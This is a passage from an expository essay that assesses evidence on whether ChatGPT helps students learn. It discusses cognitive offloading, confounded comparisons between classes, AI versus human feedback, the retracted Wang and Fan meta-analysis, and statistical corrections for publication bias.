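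This looks like the trade-off that worries Yan and colleagues, but students in a course usually know that an exam is coming. In a second experiment, with patterns of eight pictures, Grinschgl and colleagues found that people remembered more when warned about the memory test. Even with the warning, people with instant access placed 5.2 pictures correctly, compared with 6.3 for those who had to wait.

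In a third experiment, some people had to copy one picture at a time, which forced them to offload as much as possible. Those who didn't know a memory test was coming later placed 1.8 of 12 pictures correctly, while those who knew placed 4.2. The higher score is close to the 4.7 and 5.2 that people scored when they could choose how to work, so heavy offloading need not ruin memory if people want to learn. But those who knew about the test took about 45 seconds per pattern, compared with 35 for those who didn't, so the effort to remember seems to have used up the time that offloading saved. A student who uses ChatGPT to finish early is unlikely to get this benefit.

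The experiment took about an hour, and participants had no reason to care about the material, which was the positions of pictures. Studying statistics for a term is very different.

### From a better essay to a worse exam

Together these lines of research suggest how students could hand in better work and learn less.

1. ChatGPT does part of a task that the student would otherwise have done.
2. The student does less of the encoding, retrieval and checking that the task required.
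3. She stores less of the material in long-term memory.
4. On an unaided test, and above all on a delayed one, she does worse than she would have done without ChatGPT.

Research from before ChatGPT strongly supports the link between processing and storage. Retrieval practice and spacing work for many kinds of material, and Bjork and Bjork call spacing one of the most robust effects in the history of learning research. It is a little less certain that what holds for passages and formulas also holds for constructing an argument, which many students use ChatGPT to do.

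There is also good evidence that people hand over work when a tool makes it easy. According to *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on offloading, people tend to offload more than they need to, and to do it more if they were allowed to earlier. But only studies of AI use can show how much work students hand over to ChatGPT, and which parts. Researchers would need records of what the students typed, because one student in the ChatGPT group may have asked for a finished essay and another for an explanation of a single paragraph.

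The weakest step in the argument is the claim that handing over work leads students to do less useful thinking. Salomon's results are mixed, and Grinschgl and colleagues found that people can redirect the mental capacity they save. The favourable reading of cognitive load theory predicts that students will do so. Experiments with televisions or picture puzzles cannot settle whether students using ChatGPT redirect it, so this step needs direct evidence from AI studies.

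Researchers also need AI studies with delayed tests for the last step. An early lead can vanish, as the rereaders' did, so a good result on the last day of a course doesn't refute Yan and colleagues. But without delayed tests, their argument is very hard to prove wrong.

Worse performance immediately after people lose access to AI may also not mean that they have lost skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people did short arithmetic and reading tasks with an AI assistant for about ten minutes before it was taken away. They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes seems too short to lose much skill, and Riva and colleagues suggest that a drop in motivation or the change in conditions may explain the result. Their review also includes a field experiment by Bastani and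 colleagues in which high-school students did worse on an exam after practising with unrestricted AI.

Evidence from work is more encouraging, and suggests that AI assistance can raise performance while also teaching something. When a company gave 5,172 customer-support agents an AI assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and they kept part of that gain when the system went down. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best agents, so the others may have learned from its suggestions as students learn from worked examples.

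### Which effort disappeared?

The main reply to Yan and colleagues is that some difficulties don't help people learn, a point made by the same psychologists whose work supports their case. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, write that many difficulties are "undesirable during instruction and forever after". A desirable difficulty must trigger the encoding and retrieval that support learning, and the learner must be able to overcome it, so the best level of difficulty changes as she learns.

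Anyone who argues that ChatGPT harms learning by reducing effort therefore has to specify which effort it removed. A student writing an essay on why the Weimar Republic collapsed could have ChatGPT format her references, which would save her an hour without reducing what she learns about history. She could also have it decide which cause mattered most, but that is probably the main question the essay was meant to make her think about.

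Asking ChatGPT for the order of events falls in between. If she has read the chapter, asking means she misses the retrieval practice of trying to remember the order. If she hasn't, she has nothing to retrieve. A failed attempt might still help a little, since Bjork and Bjork note that calling up relevant knowledge can make later study more effective.

Yan and colleagues' argument is most convincing if students without ChatGPT would recall, plan and check their own work. But Bjork and Bjork describe rereading as a typical way to study, and they think people choose it because they misunderstand how memory works. A student who asks ChatGPT questions instead of rereading loses little retrieval practice, and she might even gain some if she asks it to quiz her.

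Yan and colleagues can partly answer this, because they name the effort they have in mind, which is reviewing the task criteria, judging drafts against them and reflecting on the reading. All of these seem worthwhile. But they have no evidence that this was the effort missing from the studies Deng and colleagues pooled. Those who claim that ChatGPT removed only pointless effort have the same problem, because they also have to show which effort it removed.

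### Offloading a task and offloading practice

Riva and colleagues frame the disagreement more usefully. They use "cognitive capital" to mean the knowledge, skills and habits that let a person or organisation learn, solve problems and adapt. They separate this from the capability of a person working with AI, because one can fall while the other rises. They argue that handing a task to a tool is often sensible, but becomes risky when a person also hands over the practice that would have taught her a skill.

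Whether a request to ChatGPT offloads a task or offloads practice depends on what the person is supposed to be able to do afterwards, so it can't be judged from the prompt or the output alone. A biologist who asks for the code to draw a chart has offloaded a task, since she needs the chart and may never need to write the code. A student on a programming course who makes the same request has offloaded her practice, since she is supposed to learn to write the code herself.

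There is little direct evidence for this distinction. Riva and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores, and offloading statistically accounted for the link. But the scores were self-reported, and the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused what. According to *Offloading items from memory*, people with poorer memories offload more, and something similar could be true of people who find critical thinking hard. The essay experiment by Fan and colleagues, which Riva and colleagues also cite, helps only a little more, because it found better essays but no significant difference in knowledge or transfer.

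People need practice to keep a skill as well as to acquire it, so the line between task and practice is also less clear than in the biologist's chart. Riva and colleagues describe endoscopists who began using an AI system (not a generative one) to detect growths in the bowel. Their detection rate in colonoscopies without the AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was responsible, experienced doctors lost some of a skill by handing over what looked like a routine task. Riva and colleagues call this kind of loss "deskilling", as distinct from "never-skilling", or failing to acquire a skill, which is the more obvious danger for students.

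They turn the distinction into a testable prediction. Where an AI that provides solutions replaces "identified formative steps", students should do worse on delayed tests of learning and transfer than students who still carry out those steps. To test this, a researcher would have to decide beforehand which steps build the skill, give one group an AI that does them, leave them to the students in another group, and test both groups after a delay. Comparing a class that uses ChatGPT with one that doesn't can't test the prediction, because nobody has specified which steps the students in either class carried out.

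## The case that the studies cannot isolate what ChatGPT does

Researchers who read the studies favourably and those who read them critically disagree about whether students learned more with ChatGPT, but both assume that it caused the difference in scores. A third group doubts that the experiments show this. In many of them, the students with ChatGPT also had something their classmates lacked, such as feedback on their drafts or help when they got stuck. Such a difference is a confound if it could explain the result instead of ChatGPT.

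Random assignment makes the students in the two groups alike on average, but their lessons can still differ in several ways at once. Pooling many confounded studies only gives a more precise estimate of a confounded effect. On this reading, the gap of about 0.7 may be real and still not support the claim that ChatGPT improves learning or the claim that it hinders it.

### Media and methods

The argument predates ChatGPT. In 1983 the educational psychologist Richard Clark reviewed media comparisons, studies that compare teaching with a technology to teaching without it. He concluded that "media do not influence learning under any conditions", any more than the truck that delivers groceries changes people's nutrition. When a lesson by television or computer produced better results, Clark credited the teaching method or content that came with it. According to *The “Media Debate”*, a textbook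 chapter, he recommended that researchers stop doing media comparisons.

Clark also proposed a test, which is to ask whether some other medium could have produced the same gain. If it could, the cause must be something the two media have in common. A student who understands standard deviation after reading ChatGPT's explanation would presumably also have understood it if a teacher had given her the same explanation, so Clark would credit the explanation.

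Robert Kozma, another education researcher, replied in 1991 that media have distinct capabilities, and that methods that use them well can affect learning. *Will Media Influence Learning?* (Kozma, 1994) develops the argument with two examples. In the first, 42 sixth graders used a program called ThinkerTools in their daily science class for two months. They pushed a dot around a screen with a joystick, and each push added a unit of force, so they could see how forces combine. Afterwards they predicted the motion of real objects better than high-school students who were on average six years older and had just studied mechanics from a textbook.

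Kozma thinks the computer probably contributed a lot, because it let children act on a force and watch what happened. But the ThinkerTools pupils also made predictions, ran experiments and debated which law fitted their results. The sixth graders in the comparison group did a unit about inventions instead, so the experiment is good evidence for the whole programme but weak evidence about the computer's part in it.

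His second example, oddly, seems to support Clark. Two groups watched the same video story about a man deciding whether he can get his boat home before sunset. One group solved the problems inside the story with a teacher's guidance, and the other practised similar calculations as ordinary word problems. On a new video problem, the first group averaged 58% and the second 29%. Both groups had the video, so the difference came from the method. Kozma would answer that the video made the better method possible, since students could search it for facts they had missed.

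Followers of Clark and Kozma would want much the same experiment on ChatGPT, in which the comparison group gets the same kind of teaching from another source. Clark's followers would want to show that ChatGPT adds nothing, and Kozma's that an answer tailored to each student's question adds something. Comparing ChatGPT with no help at all would not settle the question for either side.

Weak comparisons are common in research on educational technology. *Color Me Confounded* cites one review in which 80% of studies of augmented reality in education were media comparisons without enough control, and another in which only 26% of comparisons involving virtual reality adequately controlled the methods and content. In the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, calls the media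 comparison the dominant form of research on AI in education. He sees it as one of several weaknesses in the field, along with the publication bias that František Bartoš and colleagues found when they pooled the meta-analyses.

### Three conditions for an interpretable effect

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) apply the old debate to Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis in *ChatGPT in education*. They argue that an effect can be interpreted only if the study meets three conditions.

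1. The researchers describe precisely what the students with ChatGPT did.
2. They describe what the comparison group did, and it makes a meaningful comparison.
3. The outcome is a valid measure of learning.

The effect size g depends as much on the comparison group as on the group using ChatGPT. A g of 0.7 would be extraordinary if the comparison students were in a well-taught seminar, but it might be ordinary if they had only a worksheet. A label such as "traditional instruction" could cover either group.

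Weidlich and colleagues arrived at the conditions by contrasting the ChatGPT studies with older research on intelligent tutoring systems. Readers who know which tutoring system a study used know much about the treatment, because the system's developers decided how it adapts the material to each student. They learn very little from knowing that a study used ChatGPT, because what students get depends on what they ask for. In some of the studies that *Color Me Confounded* cites, ChatGPT corrected grammar, while in others it commented on the structure of an essay or acted as a tutor in a long conversation.

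Tutoring research has this problem too. The measured benefit of intelligent tutoring systems shrinks when the comparison students use a less adaptive tutoring program.

Weidlich and colleagues then checked a subset of the experiments in Deng and colleagues' review and found that only a small minority met all three conditions. They conclude that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled effects may overstate or understate its benefits. A study would understate them, for example, if the comparison group had an excellent teacher while the ChatGPT group got a login and no instructions.

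### A confound in numbers

Suppose a teacher randomly divides her students into two groups, and each spends an hour on the same ten probability problems. One group can ask ChatGPT for help, while the other works alone, with no notes, textbook or teacher. The next day, everyone takes a test without AI. If the ChatGPT group averages 72 and the other group 64, with a standard deviation of 16, the difference is 8/16, or 0.50 standard deviations.

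The test is unaided and the students are comparable, so this experiment is better than many real studies. But only one group had ChatGPT, and only that group had help. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of getting help, the teacher needs a third group that gets help from another source, such as the worked solutions at the back of the textbook.

If the third group averages 71, then help of any sort raised scores by 7 points and ChatGPT added 1 more, an effect of 0.06. If it averages 65, then the textbook's help raised scores by 1 point and ChatGPT added 7, an effect of 0.44. The original two-group experiment gives 0.50 in both cases. A meta-analysis of a hundred such experiments would also give 0.50, with a very narrow confidence interval, but would not show which case was true.

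It is less clear whether studies should hold study time equal. Suppose students without help gave up after forty minutes, while those with ChatGPT worked for the full hour. A strict critic would count the extra twenty minutes as a confound, because more study time could raise scores with any tool. But if ChatGPT kept students working, the extra time is part of its effect, and holding time equal would remove a real benefit from the comparison.

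### Checking 63 comparisons

In *Color Me Confounded*, a much larger check of the studies, Alyssa Lawson and four colleagues, including Weidlich, examined the 62 articles that Deng and colleagues pooled. One article had two comparison groups, which made 63 comparisons. For each comparison, two people independently judged whether the students with and without ChatGPT had the same kinds of teaching, the same amount of practice on the sort of task in the final test, and the same time to learn the material.

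The rule on teaching methods was lenient. If ChatGPT gave one group feedback, any feedback to the other group counted as a match. The team also didn't treat features special to ChatGPT, such as direct replies to a student's own questions, as confounds, which grants much of Kozma's argument. One study that passed compared students who discussed an image-processing technique with ChatGPT to students who discussed it with a teacher trained in the same style of dialogue.

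| What should be equal | Equal | Unequal | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching methods (63 comparisons) | 11 | 19 | 33 |
| Practice on the kind of task in the test (the 48 that tested learning directly) | 14 | 6 | 28 |
| Time to learn the material (63 comparisons) | 21 | 4 | 38 |

In 18 of the 19 comparisons with unequal teaching methods, the difference favoured the students with ChatGPT. Like the errors from tests taken with ChatGPT, these errors nearly all push the results in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in the pooled average.

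The missing information is harder to interpret. Teaching methods were unequal in about two thirds of the 30 comparisons where the team could judge them, but the share may be lower among the other 33. This is because the team needed a fairly complete description of both lessons to call them equal, but only one visible difference to call them unequal. Time is probably a smaller problem than the table suggests. The team did not accept a statement that both groups studied for four weeks as evidence of equal time, but two classes in the same course usually have the same timetable. Where the team could judge, time was equal or probably equal in 21 of 25 cases.

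When the team counted missing information as a failure, only 6 of the 63 comparisons met all three controls. When it assumed that unreported controls were in place, 43 did. So 20 comparisons have a known confound, and the published articles aren't detailed enough to judge another 37. Only 24 of the 63 comparison groups were described well enough for someone else to repeat the lesson, and 20 had little more than a label. Researchers described the ChatGPT groups better, with 32 full descriptions.

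The team then set aside comparisons that relied on self-reports or measured outcomes such as motivation, and seven in which students used ChatGPT on the test itself. This left 41 comparisons with a direct measure of learning.

| Result on the test | Comparable lessons | Lessons not comparable | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group significantly better | 1 | 11 | 15 | 27 |
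| Other group significantly better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Mixed or inconclusive | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 27 significant wins for ChatGPT, one came from a comparison that was clearly fair. That is the most damaging number for anyone who wants to credit ChatGPT with the gains. Only two of the 41 were clearly fair at all, and ChatGPT won one and lost the other. (The other four clean comparisons had no clear, unaided measure of learning.)

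However, the table doesn't show that confounds produced ChatGPT's wins. The team writes in a highlight at the end of the article that comparisons favourable to ChatGPT "tend to be confounded", but established this for only 11 of the 27. If confounds were responsible, ChatGPT should win more often where the lessons were unequal. It won 11 of 14 such comparisons (79%) and 15 of the 25 where it was unclear whether the lessons were equal (60%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The team acknowledges in the text that the missing information limits any inference about how confounding relates to learning gains.

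The team also coded the studies in Wang and Fan's retracted meta-analysis and found similar results. Teaching methods were equal in 4 of 46 comparisons, and the lessons were clearly fair in 2 of the 18 comparisons that favored ChatGPT. The two reviews overlap, so this adds little independent evidence.

The reliability of the coding is open to question. When members of the team first coded 31 comparisons, they agreed on only 60.33% of their answers. They then dropped two questions that had caused many of the disagreements. One was whether both groups had studied the same content, which they found too hard to judge because ChatGPT's answers vary with the prompt. After the revision, they agreed on 83.10% of answers about the design of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, and on 80.67% for the extra studies from Wang and Fan. Agreement on the test results in Deng and colleagues' review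 was 82.86%, so two readers classified 12 of 70 results differently.

These rates are just above the 80% that researchers usually ask for, but they are averages, and some categories, including the one on time, fell below that level. The rates also include agreement by chance. The team calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, and some of its values were below the usual 0.80. The team settled every disagreement by discussion, which made the final codes consistent but could not clarify vague articles.

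Lawson and her colleagues admit other limits. They checked only studies from two meta-analyses, so they may have missed more rigorous ones. Asking the original researchers for missing details might have let them classify many of the comparisons they marked unknown, but they didn't do so. And because they required equal time in both groups, they may have underestimated ChatGPT if its advantage is that students learn the same material faster.

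### When both groups get feedback

Clark's argument has a testable implication. If feedback helps students whoever gives it, much of ChatGPT's advantage should disappear once the other group gets feedback too. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled experiments in which one group got feedback from AI and the other from a teacher or classmates.

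They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 435 studies by Wisniewski and colleagues, which put the average effect of feedback from any source on learning at 0.48. That is within the range of the pooled effects for ChatGPT. A study that compares students who get feedback from ChatGPT with students who get none could therefore show a typical "ChatGPT effect" even if a teacher's comments would have worked just as well.

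Kaliisa and colleagues included 41 articles with 4,813 students. Their main estimate comes from the 11 articles that compared students' performance after the feedback. The advantage for AI was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60, so it was not statistically significant. In 14 articles that measured improvement since a pre-test, the advantage was 0.36, with an interval from −0.37 to 1.10.

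This is what Clark would expect, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The researchers searched the literature in January 2024, and only 5 of the 41 articles used generative AI. Twenty used older rule-based programs such as Grammarly, which mainly correct grammar and style. Of the 41 articles, 33 were about language and writing. A chatbot that can discuss an argument might do better than a grammar checker, or worse if it writes the argument for the student.

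The estimate is also sensitive to outliers. When Kaliisa and colleagues removed two outlying studies, it fell to 0.19 but became statistically significant (interval 0.01 to 0.36). They warn against treating a non-significant difference as proof that AI and human feedback are equally good, but elsewhere they call the same result evidence that AI is no less effective. That claim is reasonable for average performance after feedback, because the interval for all the studies goes no lower than −0.11, which makes a large disadvantage unlikely. It is much less safe for improvement since a pre-test. It is also much less safe for any one course, because the prediction interval for performance runs from −0.87 to 1.37.

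One of their subgroup results is too inconsistent to rely on. For improvement since a pre-test, the figure was −0.82 when the human feedback came from classmates and 0.72 when it came from teachers. They interpret this as an advantage for teachers over classmates. But they also define a positive number as favoring AI, which would mean that AI feedback led to more improvement than teachers' feedback but less than classmates' feedback.

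Two experiments test feedback from current-style AI more directly. In *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (2025), Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues randomly gave 90 university students feedback from a teacher, a classmate or a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, without telling them which. Teacher feedback improved the students' revised work most, and the language model's feedback improved it least. Yet students found the teacher's comments less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise their work in response. In *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024), instructors' feedback also raised scores on a programming task more than AI feedback did.

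Both experiments measured performance on a task rather than lasting learning, and 90 students in three groups is a small sample. Still, everyone got feedback and the source made a difference, so feedback from different sources isn't interchangeable. Clark could reply that the teachers wrote better comments, which is a difference of content. Either way, the results are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for ChatGPT over teaching. In the pooled studies, students who used ChatGPT may have had an advantage mostly over classmates who got less help.

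### Choosing between packages

A head teacher deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT may not care what causes the gains, only whether her students would do better with it than they do now. If her staff have no time to comment on drafts, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT's feedback is no feedback, so a study that compares ChatGPT users with unassisted students matches her choice.

*Color Me Confounded* accepts that comparing a whole package (ChatGPT together with the teaching around it) can show whether to replace the usual lesson, provided that researchers credit the package for the result and not ChatGPT alone. Clark himself accepted in 1994 that a medium can change the cost or speed of learning, and cost may be what the head teacher has to think about.

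Kaliisa and colleagues found eleven studies that compared feedback from a teacher alone with feedback from a teacher and an AI system. Six reported a significant benefit from the combination and one reported significant harm. These studies can't separate the value of the AI's comments from the value of getting more comments. A school that can't hire more teachers could still reasonably try the combination.

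But to copy a package, a school has to know what was in it, and nearly half of the ChatGPT lessons in Deng and colleagues' review are not described well enough to repeat. The school also has to know what the package was compared with and whether that resembled its own lessons, and the comparison groups are described even less well.

A school may also have a cheaper option. In the invented probability class, the head teacher would buy ChatGPT because of an 8-point gain, but she might not if she knew that the textbook's worked solutions gave 7 of those points for free. Finding this out takes a third group that gets a different kind of help, and a researcher would need the same group to isolate what ChatGPT adds. So the practical question of whether to buy ChatGPT is closer than it first appears to the scientific question of what it adds, at least for a school with more than two options.

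The package will also change as chatbots improve. Kozma pointed out that early studies of computers in classrooms tested a different, less capable medium. Deng and colleagues' studies all date from before September 2024, and a school that adopts ChatGPT now gets a more capable chatbot than those students used. A better model should preserve any gains that came from quick feedback, but if the gains came from a well-designed exercise that the older model couldn't finish on its own, that exercise may no longer work.

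## How much of the average effect survives publication bias and errors

Even if every experiment had made a fair comparison, the published average could still be wrong. Reviewers make mistakes when they copy and combine results, and experiments in which ChatGPT made no difference may never be published. Critics found both problems in Wang and Fan's retracted meta-analysis, the most widely read one on ChatGPT.

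### Wang and Fan's meta-analysis

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a meta-analysis on 6 May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and moderate effects on students' perceptions of their learning (0.456) and on higher-order thinking (0.457). They suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools.

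Within a month, readers had opened the article almost 400,000 times, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). By the time GovTech published *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026), readers had opened it 492,000 times and other researchers had cited it at least 270 times.

Six days after the original analysis was published, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers posted a re-analysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025), which had far fewer readers. Adjusting for missing studies greatly reduced the effects.

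*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, by Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway, describes numerous errors in the figures that Wang and Fan took from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting. Ingebrigtsen and Lukic corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving anything, so they urged the journal's editors to consider a retraction.

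Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) lists more of their objections: the number of included studies was inconsistent, Wang and Fan had not weighted the studies properly, and one of the studies had itself been retracted. The most serious objection was that Wang and Fan's own forest plot, a chart of each study's result and the pooled average, implied an effect of about 0.5 instead of the reported 0.867. If that is right, around 40% of the reported effect came from mistakes in the analysis, apart from any problems with the quality of the studies.

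Some of the 51 studies should not have been included. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson and her colleagues tried to code the 20 articles that Deng and colleagues had not also reviewed. One was a duplicate, one was retracted, one did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis. GovTech reports that the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi also pointed out that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group.

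The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026. In the notice, which 404 Media quotes, the editor cited "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, but did not specify the discrepancies. The editor also said that Wang and Fan had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. According to Plagiarism Today, Springer Nature confirmed that it acted largely because of Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's work.

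The retraction removes one average from the literature. It does not apply to the original experiments, and the editor did not find that ChatGPT has no effect.

### Overlap between meta-analyses

Other teams got averages similar to Wang and Fan's, so it is reasonable to argue that losing their meta-analysis changes little. But the teams drew on many of the same experiments. Of Wang and Fan's 51 articles, 31 were also in Deng and colleagues' analysis and four were unusable, so only 16 offered any new evidence.

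If both teams had made no mistakes and had weighted every article equally, their averages would have a correlation of about 0.5 solely because they share 31 articles.

Wang and Fan copied Deng and colleagues' search terms, including the spelling mistakes, according to a 2025 article by Tuomi that 404 Media quotes. Teams that run the same search tend to find and miss the same studies, and even a team with different search terms would have trouble finding an experiment that nobody wrote up. Repeating the meta-analysis therefore doesn't correct for publication bias, and estimating the size of that bias takes a different kind of calculation.

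### How publication bias inflates an average

Take experiments with 25 students in each group, and suppose that ChatGPT's true effect is 0.2 in all of them. The standard error of each result is √(2/25), or 0.283. A result is significantly in ChatGPT's favour if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means a g above

1.96 × 0.283 = 0.55.

An experiment that got exactly the right answer, 0.2, would fall well short. Only about one experiment in ten passes the threshold, and each one that does is an overestimate. If journals publish those results and nothing else, the published average is the average of the upper tail of a bell curve:

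0.2 + 0.283 × φ(1.25) / (1 − Φ(1.25)) = 0.2 + 0.283 × 1.73 = 0.69.

The threshold lies 1.25 standard errors above the true effect. φ(1.25) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(1.25) is the share of the area under the curve beyond it. A reviewer who pooled the published experiments would find a benefit more than three times the true one, even if every researcher had reported their results honestly.

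If ChatGPT had no effect, the same filter would produce a published average of 0.66. When selection is this strict, the average of small studies depends almost entirely on their sample sizes and hardly on whether the treatment works.

Publication bias inflates the results of larger studies much less, because a modest effect can be statistically significant in them. The following numbers again assume a true effect of 0.2.

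| Students per group | Standard error | Experiments with a significant win | Average of the significant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.283 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.141 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.071 | 81% | 0.22 |

Real selection is milder than this. If journals published every significant result favoring ChatGPT and one in five of the other results, the published average with 25 students per group would fall to about 0.34, which is still 70% too high. Researchers can produce a similar bias within a single study by measuring several outcomes or trying several analyses and reporting the one that came out significant, a practice called p-hacking.

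It is hard to judge how severe the selection has been for ChatGPT. Journals do publish disappointing results, since *Color Me Confounded* includes 11 of them among 41 comparisons with a direct measure of learning. But 27 of the 41 were significant wins, and a true effect of 0.2 in groups of 25 would produce a win only about one time in ten. If the true effect were 0.2 in every course, selection could explain that many wins only if about one in seventeen of the other results were published. If true effects varied between courses with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.6, selection could explain the wins with one in five of the other results published. The average effect may also be larger than 0.2. Counting wins can't separate these explanations, so statisticians look at the whole pattern of results.

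### Selection models

A selection model jointly estimates the spread of true effects and how often results on each side of a significance threshold get published. If journals publish only one in five non-significant results, noticeably fewer results will appear just below the threshold than a bell curve would predict. The analyst uses this shortage to estimate the publication rate, then gives more weight to the non-significant results that were published.

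Take 1,000 of the invented experiments with 25 students per group. About 105 are significant wins, with an average of 0.69. The other 895 average 0.14, and journals publish 179 of them. Counting each of those 179 five times gives

(105 × 0.69 + 5 × 179 × 0.14) / 1,000 = 0.20,

which is the true effect.

The correction works here because its assumptions are true. The analyst has to be right about where the thresholds lie and that true effects follow a bell curve, and she needs some published non-significant results. According to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), McShane and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use selection models just to produce one corrected number, because the estimates are so sensitive to such assumptions. They recommend trying different degrees of bias to see how much the estimate changes.

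### Regression on standard errors

In the table above, the published average falls as the studies get larger. PET and PEESE are two ways of using that pattern. In PET, the analyst fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error:

g = b₀ + b₁ × SE.

PEESE uses the squared standard error instead of SE. In both regressions, b₀ is the predicted effect for a study with a standard error of zero, meaning one so large that chance and selection no longer matter.

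Fitting both to the three published averages in the table, with more weight on the larger studies, gives a b₀ of 0.07 for PET and 0.20 for PEESE. PEESE's estimate is correct and PET's is much too low. If the true effect were zero, PET would correctly give 0, but PEESE would give 0.14. For this reason, analysts often use PET to test whether there is an effect and, if there is, PEESE to estimate its size.

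Both methods depend on the assumption that small studies have larger effects only because of selection, which is doubtful for ChatGPT. A teacher who tries ChatGPT with her own class of 25 may watch the students closely and help them write better prompts, and a trial across forty schools is unlikely to match that. Some of the extra effect in small studies would then be real, and the correction would remove it.

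There is also a technical problem. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026) note in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* that standardised effects correlate with their standard errors even if journals publish everything. This happens because the usual formula for the standard error of g contains g itself. With 25 students per group, a g of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.284 and a g of 1.2 has one of about 0.307.

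### Averaging over the corrections

To choose correctly between these methods, analysts need to know how strong the bias is, but they can't know that until they have corrected for it properly. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* describes this problem as a Catch-22.

The choice of method for correcting publication bias can change the conclusion. Sladekova and colleagues chose the method that suited each set of conditions and concluded that publication bias causes only minimal overestimation in psychology on average. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* re-analysed the same dataset with robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) and found notable overestimation in more than 60% of the meta-analyses.

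RoBMA fits many models and averages them, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) lists all 36 models, which combine two options for the average effect (it exists, or it is exactly zero), two for heterogeneity and nine for publication bias. The nine bias options are no bias, six selection models, PET and PEESE. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) gives the thresholds for the six selection models. One of them, for example, treats results differently depending on whether they are significant at the 5% level and whether they point in the expected direction.

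RoBMA has nearly eliminated the evidence for at least one effect that most scientists doubt. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* gives the example of a set of experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. The experiments gave overwhelming evidence for the ability before correction and hardly any afterwards. But the learning loss from school closures during the pandemic survived correction. Luskova and colleagues applied RoBMA and several other corrections to studies of this loss, and concluded that their preferred estimate of 0.12 standard deviations, about 30% of a school year, was robust.

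The main criticism of RoBMA is that it shrinks real effects too much. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* gives two reasons. The analyst's prior, a statement of which effect sizes seem plausible before seeing the data, can pull the estimate towards zero. RoBMA also includes models in which the effect is exactly zero, and these lower the estimate further. A small RoBMA estimate is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is small. This matters for ChatGPT because the most cited corrected estimates come from RoBMA or a similar method.

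### The corrected estimates

Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers reported that, after correction, Wang and Fan's data no longer provided evidence that ChatGPT's effect differs from zero. The phrase "no evidence for the effect" in their title is easy to misread as a finding of no effect. *LLAMA LIMA*, the living meta-analysis on mathematics, gives the corrected effect as 0.37, which is well under half of the original 0.867 but would still be worth having. Because the team started from Wang and Fan's figures, any errors in copying those figures could have carried over.

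Bartoš, Bujak, Martinková and Wagenmakers later collected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses for *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026). They analysed the individual results because averaging the 67 averages would have kept any bias in them. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected effect was 0.196, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.000 to 0.323. That is about a third of the uncorrected effect, which must have been around 0.6.

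In a class with a standard deviation of 15 marks, an effect of 0.196 is a gain of three marks. But the prediction interval is wide, from −1.521 to 1.908. If the true effects follow a bell curve, an interval that wide means a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 between studies, and about four in ten similar studies would have a true effect below zero. No subgroup of studies showed consistent benefits.

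The 67 meta-analyses cover artificial intelligence in general, including systems much older than ChatGPT, so 0.196 is not an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The team found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023, which is some reason to think the figure applies to chatbots too. But the pool mixes many technologies, and so much variation could easily hide a true difference between intelligent tutoring systems and chatbots.

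Other ways of helping students also look less effective after correction for publication bias. In *Publication bias inflates estimates of the effectiveness of common educational interventions*, Betthäuser, Konechni and colleagues (2026) found that, of the supplementary interventions they studied, only tutoring had consistently positive and significant effects after correction. Comparing a corrected effect of 0.2 for AI with an uncorrected effect for an older method therefore makes AI look worse than it is, and the opposite comparison makes it look better.

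Correcting for publication bias also doesn't separate tests taken with ChatGPT from tests taken without it.

### Errors in other meta-analyses

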